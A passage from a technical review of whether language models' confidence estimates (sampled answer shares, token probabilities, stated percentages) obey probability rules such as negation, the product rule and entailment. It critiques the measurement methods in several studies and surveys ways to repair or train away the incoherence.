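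On normalization, stated confidence totals differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, and token probability totals by 4.132. A total can be at most 1 too low, so most of these totals must have been far too high. For example, a model that gave six different answers to a question and stated 100% confidence in each would have a deviation of 5. Cluster shares have no deviation, but only because shares of one sample always sum to 1.

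This is a good reason not to treat the stated numbers as a distribution over answers. It is weaker evidence that the model contradicts itself, because the model gave each number at the end of a separate conversation in which it had reasoned its way to that answer. The metric also penalizes totals below 1, which can be coherent because the right answer may not be in the sample. For example, Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models in the study, got no answer right and apparently stated a confidence of 0 every time. Its stated confidence was coherent and accurate, but the metric gives it a deviation of 1.

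### Why near certainty looks coherent

The ranking reverses on two-step questions. The average deviation from the product rule was 0.060 for stated confidence, 0.268 for token probability and 0.257 for cluster probability. Cluster probability violated entailment monotonicity on 31 per cent of questions, and stated confidence appears to have violated it on 4.9 per cent.

Matta and colleagues attribute the low figures to saturation. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence for every question. The product of its confidences in two steps is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, only 0.05 below its confidence in the full question and close to the deviation they measured. A constant confidence also never violates monotonicity. But if the model gives six mutually exclusive answers to one question, its confidences in them add up to 5.7, when coherent probabilities would add up to at most 1.

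Cluster probability was also much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for token probability and 55.9 per cent for stated confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A readout that separates easy questions from hard ones has more opportunities to break a constraint than one that hardly varies, so the comparison doesn't establish that stated confidence is more coherent.

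### How much of the 31 per cent is noise?

The figures for cluster probability also don't cleanly measure its incoherence. The product-rule test mixes the share of the most common answer with the share of the correct one, and a coherent model can fail the monotonicity test if it assigns high probability to a different first step. Matta and colleagues give no noise floor for either test.

The noise floor for monotonicity could be high. If a coherent model is certain of the first step, the full question and the second step have the same true confidence, say 0.70. With 16 samples of each, the full question will get the larger share 42 per cent of the time by chance. If the true confidences are 0.58 and 0.70, as in the *Middlemarch* example, chance still reverses the order nearly one time in five. Questions that the model always answers the same way produce ties, so the overall noise rate depends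 on how many such questions there were. Without the distribution of confidences, we can't say how much of the 31 per cent is noise.

Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't responsible. They tested six models with 4, 8 and 16 samples per question. The difference in confidence between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508 as the number of samples increased, whereas noise should shrink. However, the largest cluster's share can't fall below 1/4 with four samples or 1/16 with sixteen. If one wording always gets the same answer and another gets a different answer every time, the measured difference is 0.75 with four samples and 0.94 with sixteen. Some of the growth may come from this limit. They also ran the check only on paraphrases, not on two-step questions.

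For the main model, the average difference between two paraphrases was 0.163. With 16 samples, sampling noise alone would produce a difference of up to 0.14, though less for facts the model knows well. They hold that we can attribute a structural violation to the model's beliefs if the estimator is stable under paraphrase. Cluster probability wasn't stable, so by that rule we can't yet do so here.

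Five other models gave similar results. Their product-rule deviations ranged from 0.244 to 0.320, and they violated monotonicity on 14 to 40 per cent of questions. The published standard errors imply only 14 to 40 questions per model, so the 40 per cent for Llama-3-8B is probably 14 violations out of 35.

### Does better calibration bring coherence?

Matta and colleagues say that common ways of improving calibration leave the structural violations unchanged. Their main evidence comes from two interventions on models from 2024.

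One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Nemotron is a version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training of this kind. Its cluster probabilities had a lower calibration error than Llama's (0.325 compared with 0.365), but its product-rule deviation was 15 per cent higher, and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

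The other was to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama-3-8B. Calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, and sensitivity to paraphrase hardly changed (0.498 to 0.488). But the product-rule deviation fell from 0.244 to 0.144, which contradicts the general claim. With about 35 questions in each condition, a drop of that size would be roughly two standard errors, so it may be real. The 15 per cent rise in the larger model could easily be chance. These results are compatible with calibration and coherence changing independently, but they are too few and too noisy to show that they do.

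Even if calibration and coherence did move together, calibration wouldn't tell us which readout is the most coherent, because researchers disagree about which is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probability, and others that favour agreement among samples. It finds that the better of two signals can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

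### Four ways to elicit a number

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, compared several methods on one set of linked claims, but none of the methods uses cluster probability. GPT-4o wrote 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim also has a negation, a more specific version and a more general version, for a total of 2,068. The researchers checked the claims by hand and tested seven models from 2023 and 2024.

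The simplest method asks the model for a percentage five times and averages the answers. A second also tells the model to think step by step. A third has the model write six arguments for and against the claim, and against each other, then calculates a score from the strengths the model assigns them. All three depend on numbers the model states, and they gave almost the same result. On average across the models, the values for a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 72, 73 and 71 per cent of cases.

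The fourth method, available only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, averages the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "95" has a probability of 0.80 and "90" most of the rest, the result is about 94. The method uses the output layer, but it doesn't measure the token probability of "yes". Its result is close to the average we would get by asking for the stated number very many times, so it removes nearly all the sampling noise. Yet 55 per cent of GPT-4o mini's pairs missed by more than 0.10, compared with 53 per cent for five samples. For GPT-4o, it was 58 per cent compared with 59. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the incoherence of these stated numbers.

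The fourth method did seem to help when a claim became more specific. GPT-4o gave the more specific version a lower probability in 76 per cent of cases, up from 66 per cent with the simplest method. But Freedman and Toni count equal probabilities as failures, although the axioms allow them. Models tend to output round numbers, which often tie. Averaging over tokens breaks most ties, which may account for some of the improvement.

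They doubted that sampling-based methods like semantic entropy could represent uncertainty about the world. The doubt is reasonable for claims like theirs, because a model might represent a claim as 70 per cent likely but answer "yes" every time we ask whether it is true. The "yes" cluster would then have a probability of 1.

### Constraints on the next word

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested token probabilities in twelve base models with up to 14 billion parameters. It used pairs of sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a ___" and "A Golden Retriever is not a ___" to check whether the model treats "dog" as an acceptable next word in exactly one of them.

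We can't answer that directly from the raw probabilities, because many acceptable words share the probability for the next position. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by the effective number of plausible continuations. If that number is 50 and "dog" has a raw probability of 0.02, its odds rise from about 0.02 to about 1, so its adjusted probability is about 0.5.

They then treat the two adjusted probabilities, a and b, as independent and calculate the chance that exactly one of the words is acceptable:

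a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

A pair passes if this exceeds 0.5 (the value for a model that gives 0.5 to everything), which happens only when one of a and b is above 0.5 and the other is below. The test is lenient about size, since probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40 pass even though they sum to 1.30. The models still passed only 16 to 23 per cent of the negation pairs. They passed 49 to 68 per cent of the pairs of incompatible categories, such as mammal and reptile.

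Larger models did worse on implications. If a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as acceptable as "dog". Gemma 3 beat the baseline on 80 per cent of implications with 270 million parameters, but on only 45 per cent with 12 billion. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that large models reason worse. A likely explanation is that larger models have learned that people call a Golden Retriever a dog and rarely a mammal. The adjustment for competing words may not fully remove the effect of that habit, so the models may prefer the more natural word without doubting that dogs are mammals.

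These results don't transfer to cluster probabilities for questions. The models completed statements rather than judging whether they were true, and a low score can mean that the adjustment failed.

### The figures side by side

Only figures in the same row of this table are comparable, because they come from the same model and questions. An empty cell means no test appears to exist.

| Constraint and measure | Model and study | Cluster probability | Token probability | Stated confidence | Answers per question |
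|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: average gap between the sum and 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | | 0.293 | 0.122 | 1 |
| Negation: both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 | Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | | 42% | 12% | 1 |
| Negation: both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 | Qwen3-14B base, Richardson and colleagues | | 79% | | 1 |
| Negation: gap above 0.10 | Seven older models, Freedman and Toni | | | 72% | 5 |
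| Rival answers: average distance of the total from 1 | Qwen-30B-A3B, Matta and colleagues | 0 (by construction) | 4.132 | 5.055 | 16 |
| Product rule: average deviation | Qwen-30B-A3B, Matta and colleagues | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.060 | 16 |
| Entailment: questions with a violation | Qwen-30B-A3B, Matta and colleagues | 31% | not given | 4.9% | 16 |
| Total probability: average gap in log-odds | GPT-6.1 Sol, Potash | | | 0.08 | 1 |
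| Open question and its yes/no form: average gap | | | | | |

The two rows on the same side of 0.5 use the same calculation, but one is for answers to yes/no questions and the other is for adjusted next-word probabilities.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) comes close to filling some of the gaps. It compares repeated sampling, true/false token probability and stated confidence on the same multiple-choice questions, whose options join claims with "and" or "or". But it scores these methods by how well they pick the right option rather than by their coherence. It also asks for stated confidence in each claim and in its negation separately, then rescales the two numbers, which removes any inconsistency between them that a coherence test would measure.

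### What can be inferred for yes/no questions

When a model answers a yes/no question immediately, its cluster probability can't be much more coherent than its token probability, because the two are nearly the same at temperature 1. Qwen3.8-27B had a gap of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for stated confidence, so asking it for a percentage would probably give more coherent numbers than sampling its answers.

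Lowering the temperature would probably make cluster probabilities less coherent. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every cluster probability is 0 or 1. Pairs with probabilities on opposite sides of 0.5 would sum to 1, but the 42 per cent with both on the same side would sum to 0 or 2, so the average gap would be about 0.42.

Qwen3.8-27B may be an unusually bad case, but it is probably not the only one. Li and colleagues cite an audit called Jevify, which tested several systems on 4,749 sets of related questions. Sure loss was 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special tuning, compared with 0.081 for Jev, the commercial model trained to return probabilities.

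No study appears to have compared cluster probability with stated confidence on a statement and its negation when the model reasons before answering, so it is still unclear which is more coherent in that case.

### What can be inferred for open questions

For a single open question, cluster probability has the advantage that its values automatically sum to 1, for example when a model's answers are divided among Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Token probability and stated confidence require a separate judgement of each city, and in Matta and colleagues' data such judgements often summed to several times that. Rescaling them corrects the total but not necessarily the proportions.

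The advantage doesn't extend to linked questions. Calderon and colleagues' results imply that cluster probabilities often change when a question is reversed, at least without reasoning. The product-rule deviation of 0.257 also suggests incoherence, but we can't say how much because the test is flawed. We also can't tell from either result whether another readout would have done better on the same propositions.

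Results on yes/no questions also don't show whether a model's answers to open questions are coherent, because the model may reliably confirm a name that it rarely produces when the question doesn't supply it.

### A fair test

A fair test would use one model with public weights, so that researchers can obtain cluster probability, token probability and stated confidence for the same questions. Li and colleagues' 960 plain and negated questions could supply the yes/no part. The open-ended part needs facts with one right answer, and each fact needs an open question, a yes/no question, a converse and a full set of subquestions. Researchers should run every question with reasoning off and with it on, sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

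Twenty sampled answers per question are enough to compare readouts by their average gap, but judging individual pairs would take more. Suppose all 480 negation pairs have a true gap of 0.10, so the mean squared gap is 0.010. After correcting for sampling variance, 20 answers per question would estimate this mean with a standard error of about 0.002, and 100 answers would reduce the error to about 0.0007. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports that both common estimates of semantic entropy are too low, so entropy is a poor substitute for this calculation.

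The sampled shares also have to be unbiased. Wang and Stengel-Eskin count the answer they are scoring as one of its own matches. With ten further samples, an answer whose true probability is 0.50 then gets an average estimate of 6/11, or about 0.55. That may not matter for ranking answers, but in a coherence test it creates a false gap of about 0.05. The test should therefore leave the answer that supplies the proposition out of the count.

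Each readout needs its own noise floor. Li and colleagues estimate it by asking each question twice, adding the change in the statement's probability to the change in its negation's, and dividing the absolute value of the sum by √2. If the Canberra statement went from 0.85 to 0.80 and its negation from 0.35 to 0.36, the changes would be −0.05 and 0.01, and this pair would contribute 0.04/√2 ≈ 0.03. For cluster probability, each repeat must use a complete new batch of samples.

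Li and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline, as they acknowledge. Potash's method can supply one. He asked some of his linked sets of questions in three wordings and calculated the signed gap r for each wording. If r̄ is a set's average gap over the wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over these sets, then

persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3).

For gaps of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, r̄² is 0.040 and σ² is 0.010, so the persistent gap is √(0.040 − 0.010/3), or about 0.19. If each wording gets its own samples, σ² includes both sampling noise and the effect of wording, so subtracting σ²/3 removes both. Sampling 20 answers for each of three wordings of the 960 questions would take 57,600 short replies.

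The comparison also has to match confidence. Li and colleagues kept only pairs where the two systems' probabilities for the original statement differed by at most 0.10. This rule would also work for two readouts of one model, but a noisy cluster share will sometimes match the other readout by luck, so one half of the samples should select the pairs and the other half should measure the gap.

A check for informativeness catches readouts that are coherent but uninformative. Li and colleagues took the label with the highest "yes" probability for each text. It matched the reference label 64 per cent of the time for Jev and 56 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, so Jev's coherence did not come from uninformative probabilities. The proposed test should report each readout's gap alongside how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. It should also include both negations and sets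 of three exclusive answers, because a readout that always gives the same probability can't be coherent on both.

Researchers could also use the yes/no questions without reasoning to check the procedure. On these questions, the sampled shares should match the token probabilities, apart from sampling noise and answers that begin with neither "yes" nor "no". A larger difference would suggest a mistake in the sampling settings or the grouping, which researchers would have to correct before interpreting the open questions.

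## Why do the violations arise, and can they be removed?

The violations probably have at least four causes: the model answers each question in a separate prompt without seeing its earlier answers, it leans towards "yes" or "no", its answers change with the wording, and some sampling settings sharpen the distribution of answers. Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributes in a current model. Researchers have removed most of the incoherence between particular kinds of question, but their fixes have rarely made the answers much more accurate. No study appears to have tested whether a fix makes a model's sampled answers to open questions consistent with its answers to the matching yes/no questions.

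### No record of earlier answers

When two linked questions are asked in separate prompts, the first answer isn't part of the input for the second. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* therefore distinguishes the "agent of the model", whose beliefs would have to hold across all conversations, from the "agent of the context", which lasts for one conversation. If A and B can't both be true, and a conversation already gives 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, the only sensible continuation for "A or B" is 70 per cent, provided the model knows the addition rule. This fits the finding that asking linked questions together removes most of the incoherence in stated confidence.

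But the missing record can't fully explain the violations, because a model with one fixed credence in each proposition would give matching answers across separate prompts. Something else must make the answers differ, and a shared record lets the model fit later answers to earlier ones.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that the violations come from the training objective. Next-token training scores a model on how well it predicts the text that follows each context, and never compares the probabilities the model gives one proposition in two contexts. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it wrote 70 per cent of the formal texts and only 30 per cent of the informal ones. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal prompt and 0.30 after an informal one. If these probabilities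 set the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, a bettor can buy one for 30 cents, sell another for 70 cents, and make 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't remove the difference, because 0.70 and 0.30 are the correct predictions of the text.

Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the predictor is perfectly rational, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. He replies that a user's choice of style or language is no evidence about the claim itself, so a good imitation of the training data isn't a good set of credences.

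The argument shows how incoherence could arise between styles, but not within one style. In the example, the probabilities of the claim and its negation still sum to 1 after each kind of prompt. Qwen3.8-27B often failed Li, He and Li's negation test although the two questions had nearly the same wording, so those failures must have another cause.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

That problem looks like a bias towards answering "no". Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs and accepted both in 4. If the model had ignored the word "not", it should have accepted both far more often, because one label in three was correct.

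A simple model of a lean adds a constant to the log-odds of every "yes". For Qwen's average probabilities of 0.238 for "the label is X" and 0.498 for "the label is not X", a lean of −0.59 would leave underlying values of 0.36 and 0.64. These are close to the coherent averages of one third and two thirds. The same lean doesn't fit everything, however. The averages for the entailment label alone, 0.11 and 0.42, would need a lean of about −1.2. (These are rough figures, since an average can hide large differences between texts.)

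The lean may also depend on what the model knows. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute overconfidence partly to a tendency to accept claims about unfamiliar topics. Dragonevskiy found a similar dependence on knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, though his measurements don't show which way the model leaned. He compared token probabilities for statements with those for their negations and paraphrases. The median gap was almost zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.86 for comparisons of two mountains' heights and 0.96 for comparisons of two rivers' lengths. The largest possible gap is 1, so the model typically gave confident answers to these comparisons that contradicted each other.

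### Wording and format

Andrews and Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, and Matta and colleagues all found that changes to a prompt can change the probability even when the question's meaning stays the same. Matta and colleagues contradict themselves on whether larger models do better. They report in their results section that smaller models are more sensitive to these changes, but write in their discussion that sensitivity grows with size among the Llama 3 models.

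Dragonevskiy changed the language and the answer format together, asking for "yes" or "no" in Russian and "true" or "false" in English. The median gap between 1 and the sum of a negation pair's probabilities was 0.94 in Russian and 0.33 in English for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the 7B model, it was 0.08 in Russian and 0.21 in English. The lean therefore isn't a fixed property of the model, and neither format is reliably better.

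Some apparent sensitivity to wording is measurement error. In Dragonevskiy's first run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled one option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted some answers. He discarded that run. In a third format, with numbered options, the model's answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped after an irrelevant introduction. The faulty answers passed his validity filter because the expected tokens still held most of the probability. He found these problems by comparing formats, and a study that used only one would have reported the errors as the model's beliefs.

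### How sharpening creates violations

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely answers likelier, which can turn coherent credences into incoherent cluster probabilities. Suppose a model has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three answers, exactly one of which is right, and its sampled answers match these credences at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the open question, the first answer then gets

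0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.16 / 0.34 = 0.47.

The question "Is it the first?" has only two answers, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so "yes" gets

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31.

A credence of 0.40 in the first answer becomes 0.47 when the question is open and 0.31 when it is yes/no. It rises in the open form because the first answer is more likely than any single alternative, and falls in the yes/no form because the alternatives combined are more likely than the first answer.

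| Temperature | First answer to the open question | "Yes" to "Is it the first?" | "Yes" to "Is it not the first?" | Sum of "yes" for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The negation pair's probabilities sum to 1 in every row. A paraphrase of either question would get the same probability as the original, since both start from the same credence. A model can therefore pass the negation and paraphrase tests perfectly and still be badly incoherent across question forms.

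Goldstein analyses the case in the last row, where the program always picks the most likely answer. If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of two incompatible claims and 0.8 to "one or the other", it answers "no", "no" and "yes". He extends the argument to stated confidence by considering a model that is unsure which of these sets of probabilities is correct.

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
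| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely number is 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B". These three stated numbers are incoherent together, even though each row is coherent. The weighted averages of the columns are 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which are coherent.

Random sampling can make single answers contradict each other outright, which Goldstein counts as a further problem, but sampling at a temperature of 1 does not make cluster probabilities incoherent. Over many samples, each cluster's share approaches the model's own probability for that cluster, so if the model's probabilities are coherent, the shares will be too. Goldstein's conclusion that language models can never be ideally rational depends on judging them by individual outputs.

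Sharpening can also make the probabilities of ranking claims incoherent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, mention voting paradoxes as a possible reason why models trained on many texts become inconsistent. Suppose a third of the texts rank three rivers by length as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Each of the claims "A is longer than B", "B is longer than C" and "C is longer than A" then has a probability of 2/3. These probabilities are coherent. They sum to 2, which is the maximum possible because at most two of the claims can be true together. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability rises to 0.80 and the sum rises to 2.40, which exceeds that maximum.

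### Temperature acts on tokens

The calculation for the open question is exact if sampling sharpens whole answers. Real temperature settings sharpen each token in turn, so the result depends on how the answers are split into tokens. For example, if the three answers are Paris at 0.4 and New York and New Delhi at 0.3 each, and "New" is a single token, the first choice is between "Paris" at 0.4 and "New" at 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, Paris gets 0.31 and the other two cities get 0.35 each, whereas sharpening whole answers would have given Paris 0.47. The open question happens to agree here with "Is it Paris?", which also gives 0.31, although Paris has dropped from first place to last.

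Different wordings of one answer have a similar effect. If the model divides the 0.4 equally between two wordings that start with different tokens, squaring gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for that answer and 0.09 for each of the others. Its share is then 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. We therefore can't predict the direction of the error in an open question from the credences alone.

One-token yes/no answers are simpler. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible tokens, we can undo a temperature of 0.5 by taking the square root of the odds, which turns a probability of 0.31 back into 0.40. With few samples, sampling again at a temperature of 1 is safer.

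Sharpening can't explain Qwen3.8-27B's negation gap, because Li, He and Li read the token probabilities without sharpening them. It may matter more for the results of Matta and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose a coherent model has credences of 0.80 and 0.70 in the two steps of a question and 0.56 in the full answer. If every question has two possible answers, sharpening whole answers at that temperature raises these credences to 0.941, 0.845 and 0.618. The product of the steps is then 0.795, about 0.18 above the credence in the full answer. Matta and colleagues measured an average deviation of 0.257. This comparison is only a rough indication, because their main model reasoned before answering, but repeating the test at a temperature of 1 would be an easy way to check how much of the incoherence comes from sharpening.

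Training might also sharpen the probabilities of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damaged the calibration of cluster probabilities. It may have done so by exaggerating the differences in probability between answers, though this is a guess. If so, the same violations could appear at a temperature of 1.

### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

The simplest repair is to adjust the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent values without changing the model. For the Canberra pair, this changes 0.85 and 0.35 to 0.75 and 0.25.

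This repair is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error of incoherent probabilities, whichever outcome is true. If each set of probabilities is treated as a point, the coherent sets form a convex region (one with no dents) that contains every possible outcome. Moving a point from outside the region to the nearest place in it brings the point closer to every outcome. For the Canberra pair, the error falls from 0.145 to 0.125 if Canberra is the capital and from 1.145 to 1.125 if it isn't. Predd and colleagues proved the result for full coherence in 2009, and Dragonevskiy extends it to repairs that enforce only some of the constraints.

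The guarantee covers the total error, but not each answer or the number of correct verdicts. Dragonevskiy tried the repair on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 412 propositions about real places and people. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on negation pairs, but fell by 3.3 points, from about 50 to 47 per cent, on pairs that expressed one proposition in two ways. The repair averages the two probabilities in these pairs, so a confident wrong answer can outweigh a less confident right one. But accuracy on these pairs was no better than guessing before the repair, and with so few propositions the drop may be due to chance.

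The best way to repair the probabilities depends on what made them incoherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in a statement, but a lean toward "no" lowers the log-odds of each "yes" answer by 1.5. Its "yes" probabilities are then 0.67 for the statement and 0.02 for the negation. The nearest coherent pair gives the statement 0.82. The midpoint on the log-odds scale, which Paleka and colleagues' correction uses, gives 0.90, because a constant lean affects both answers equally and cancels out. If random changes in wording caused the gap, there would be no such reason to prefer the log-odds scale.

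The calculation doesn't change the model, so its corrections don't carry over to new questions. Someone has to add each new question to the set, specify how it relates to the others and repeat the calculation. The calculation is quick for pairs and triples. For large sets with arbitrary logical links, even checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Choosing a consistent set of answers

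Another repair chooses among answers instead of adjusting probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2022 with their system ConCoRD. More recently, *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* has a language model propose several scored answers to each question. A separate program then finds the combination with the highest total score among those that break no logical rule, and provides a certificate that others can check.

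Suppose a model is asked separate yes/no questions about three answers, exactly one of which is right, and its "yes" probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely reply to each question is "no", which would reject all three answers. Multiplying the reply probabilities gives a score of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196 for accepting only the first answer, and 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 for accepting only the second or only the third. The program therefore accepts the first answer and rejects the others.

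These answers are consistent, but the procedure has replaced a 40 per cent credence with a "yes". The procedure suits applications that need one usable set of answers, such as filling in a database. It doesn't produce coherent cluster probabilities, except in the trivial sense that 1, 0 and 0 are coherent.

The certificate guarantees only that the answers are consistent with the rules, so they may still be wrong. Whether accuracy improves depends on whether the model's reliable answers outweigh its mistakes. The method works for any kind of link that someone can write as a rule, but it doesn't change the model, so it has to run again for each new set of questions.

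### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

A model might represent probabilities more coherently inside the network than in its answers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* with questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 and the probability of rolling anything else. They took the embedding of each question from Gemma-2-9b, a 2024 model. The embedding is the list of numbers that the network's last layer computes before the model predicts the next token.

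A smaller network learned to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it. It also had to rebuild the embedding of the opposite question after the program flipped the sign of the first number, z. This encourages the network to store in z whatever distinguishes an event from its opposite. They then read z as log-odds:

P = e^z / (1 + e^z).

Flipping the sign of z turns P into 1 − P. The training used no true probabilities and none of the model's stated answers.

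On 480 new dice events, they compared three sets of probabilities. Squared error is the average squared difference from the true probability.

| Method | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Probabilities recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of probabilities by its sum, which needs no training, reduced the gap further. The rescaled probabilities were probably more coherent than the recovered ones. Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference in coherence between the two, but their 95 per cent intervals don't overlap.

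The comparison also favors the embeddings. A question's embedding is the same every time, but the model stated its numbers at a temperature of 1, so some of the 0.137 gap may be sampling noise. Comparing the embeddings with the average of many stated numbers would be fairer.

The sign flip was essential to the method. Without it in training, the gap on new events was 0.346. The full method worked for dice with new numbers of sides and rolls, but Zhu and colleagues tested only events and their opposites, and leave conjunctions and other constraints to future work.

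### Training on consistent texts and rules

Betz and Richardson tested whether training on consistent texts prevents the violations, as it should if inconsistent texts are the only cause. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences rank 200 objects using two relations, equivalent to "less than" and "greater than". The relations follow two rules: if a is less than b, then b is greater than a, and if b is also less than c, then a is less than c.

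The models' degrees of belief were incoherent even after training on consistent texts. Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts that expressed its current beliefs and trained it further on those texts. The beliefs gradually became more coherent and more consistent with the rules. This further training also helped the models adjust related beliefs after they received new evidence. Without the further training, the models' beliefs were less coherent.

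This shows that a network can learn coherence from its own output, at least in a very small world. It doesn't show that the network's beliefs become more accurate, since a model trained on its own mistakes could become consistently wrong. It is also unclear whether the method works in ordinary language, where the rules are less tidy and a model can't easily identify which of its own texts are consistent.

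In 2024, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari tackled the problem more directly by penalizing a model during training when its answers break a fixed set of facts and rules. Dragonevskiy points out that such methods require someone to list the facts and rules in advance.

Coherence can also improve when a model isn't trained for it. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. This makes sense because perfectly accurate forecasts would also be coherent. He also cites Kim and colleagues, who reduced drift in a model's repeated answers by fine-tuning it for self-consistency.

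### Training against Dutch books

Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed betting profit as a penalty during training. The calculation requires only the model's probabilities and the logical links between the questions, not the right answers. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish a well-informed model from a badly informed one, and Andrews recommends it only alongside other training signals.

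In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou apply a penalty of this kind to Dutch books built from four types of logical link. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. They report that it improves coherence more than training on correct answers with the Brier score does, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. In the abstract, they give no figures and don't say whether accuracy improved. In a companion paper whose abstract is otherwise nearly the same, they omit the method and call training against conjunction or entailment violations "unexplored". The result therefore needs confirmation.

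The most detailed results come from Dragonevskiy, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts while penalizing the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent probabilities, both between a statement and its negation and between the Russian and English forms of a question. In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated the profit from negation, but the models from two of the four runs could no longer answer questions that required a chain of comparisons. Some of the trained models gave everything a probability near 0.5. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Both patterns are coherent, so the penalty alone doesn't prevent them. Mohammad and Hasan similarly warn that a model can pass a negation test by never committing to an answer.

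A second experiment added a Brier penalty for wrong probabilities on statements with known answers. The table compares ten runs of this method with ten trained on facts alone. Profits are per unit staked, so the profit on a negation pair is half the gap.

| Measure | Before training | Facts alone | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation pairs (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
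| Profit from Russian and English forms | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity (not penalized) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent. Adding the penalties removed nearly all the negation profit with little or no loss of accuracy. The two-point gain on new facts is within the variation between runs.

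Part of the improvement came from the Brier penalty, which on its own reduced the negation profit to 0.118 because it also trained the model on the right answer to each negated statement. It didn't reduce the profit from the two language forms, so the reduction there came from the penalty on betting profits.

### Does trained coherence carry over?

The training transferred to some new questions but not all. Violations of transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C) fell below their original level, even though Dragonevskiy never penalized them. Conjunctions did not improve in the first experiment, where the profit was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.118, so the penalty seems to have prevented damage there without repairing existing violations.

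The training also transferred to a new way of expressing negation. Phi-3.5, a model from another developer, was trained on "it is not the case that" and tested on "it is false that", both in Russian. The median profit was 0.126 after training on facts alone and 0.005 after training with the penalties. The latter figure was even closer to zero when the test used the training wording, so a small part of the gain depended on that wording.

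Larger models may be harder to train this way. With the same settings, one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 51 per cent accuracy on new facts. Four later runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger Brier penalty all avoided this, but that is a small sample. All these results come from one researcher's paper, which has not been peer reviewed. He planned the experiments in advance but kept the plans in his own files.

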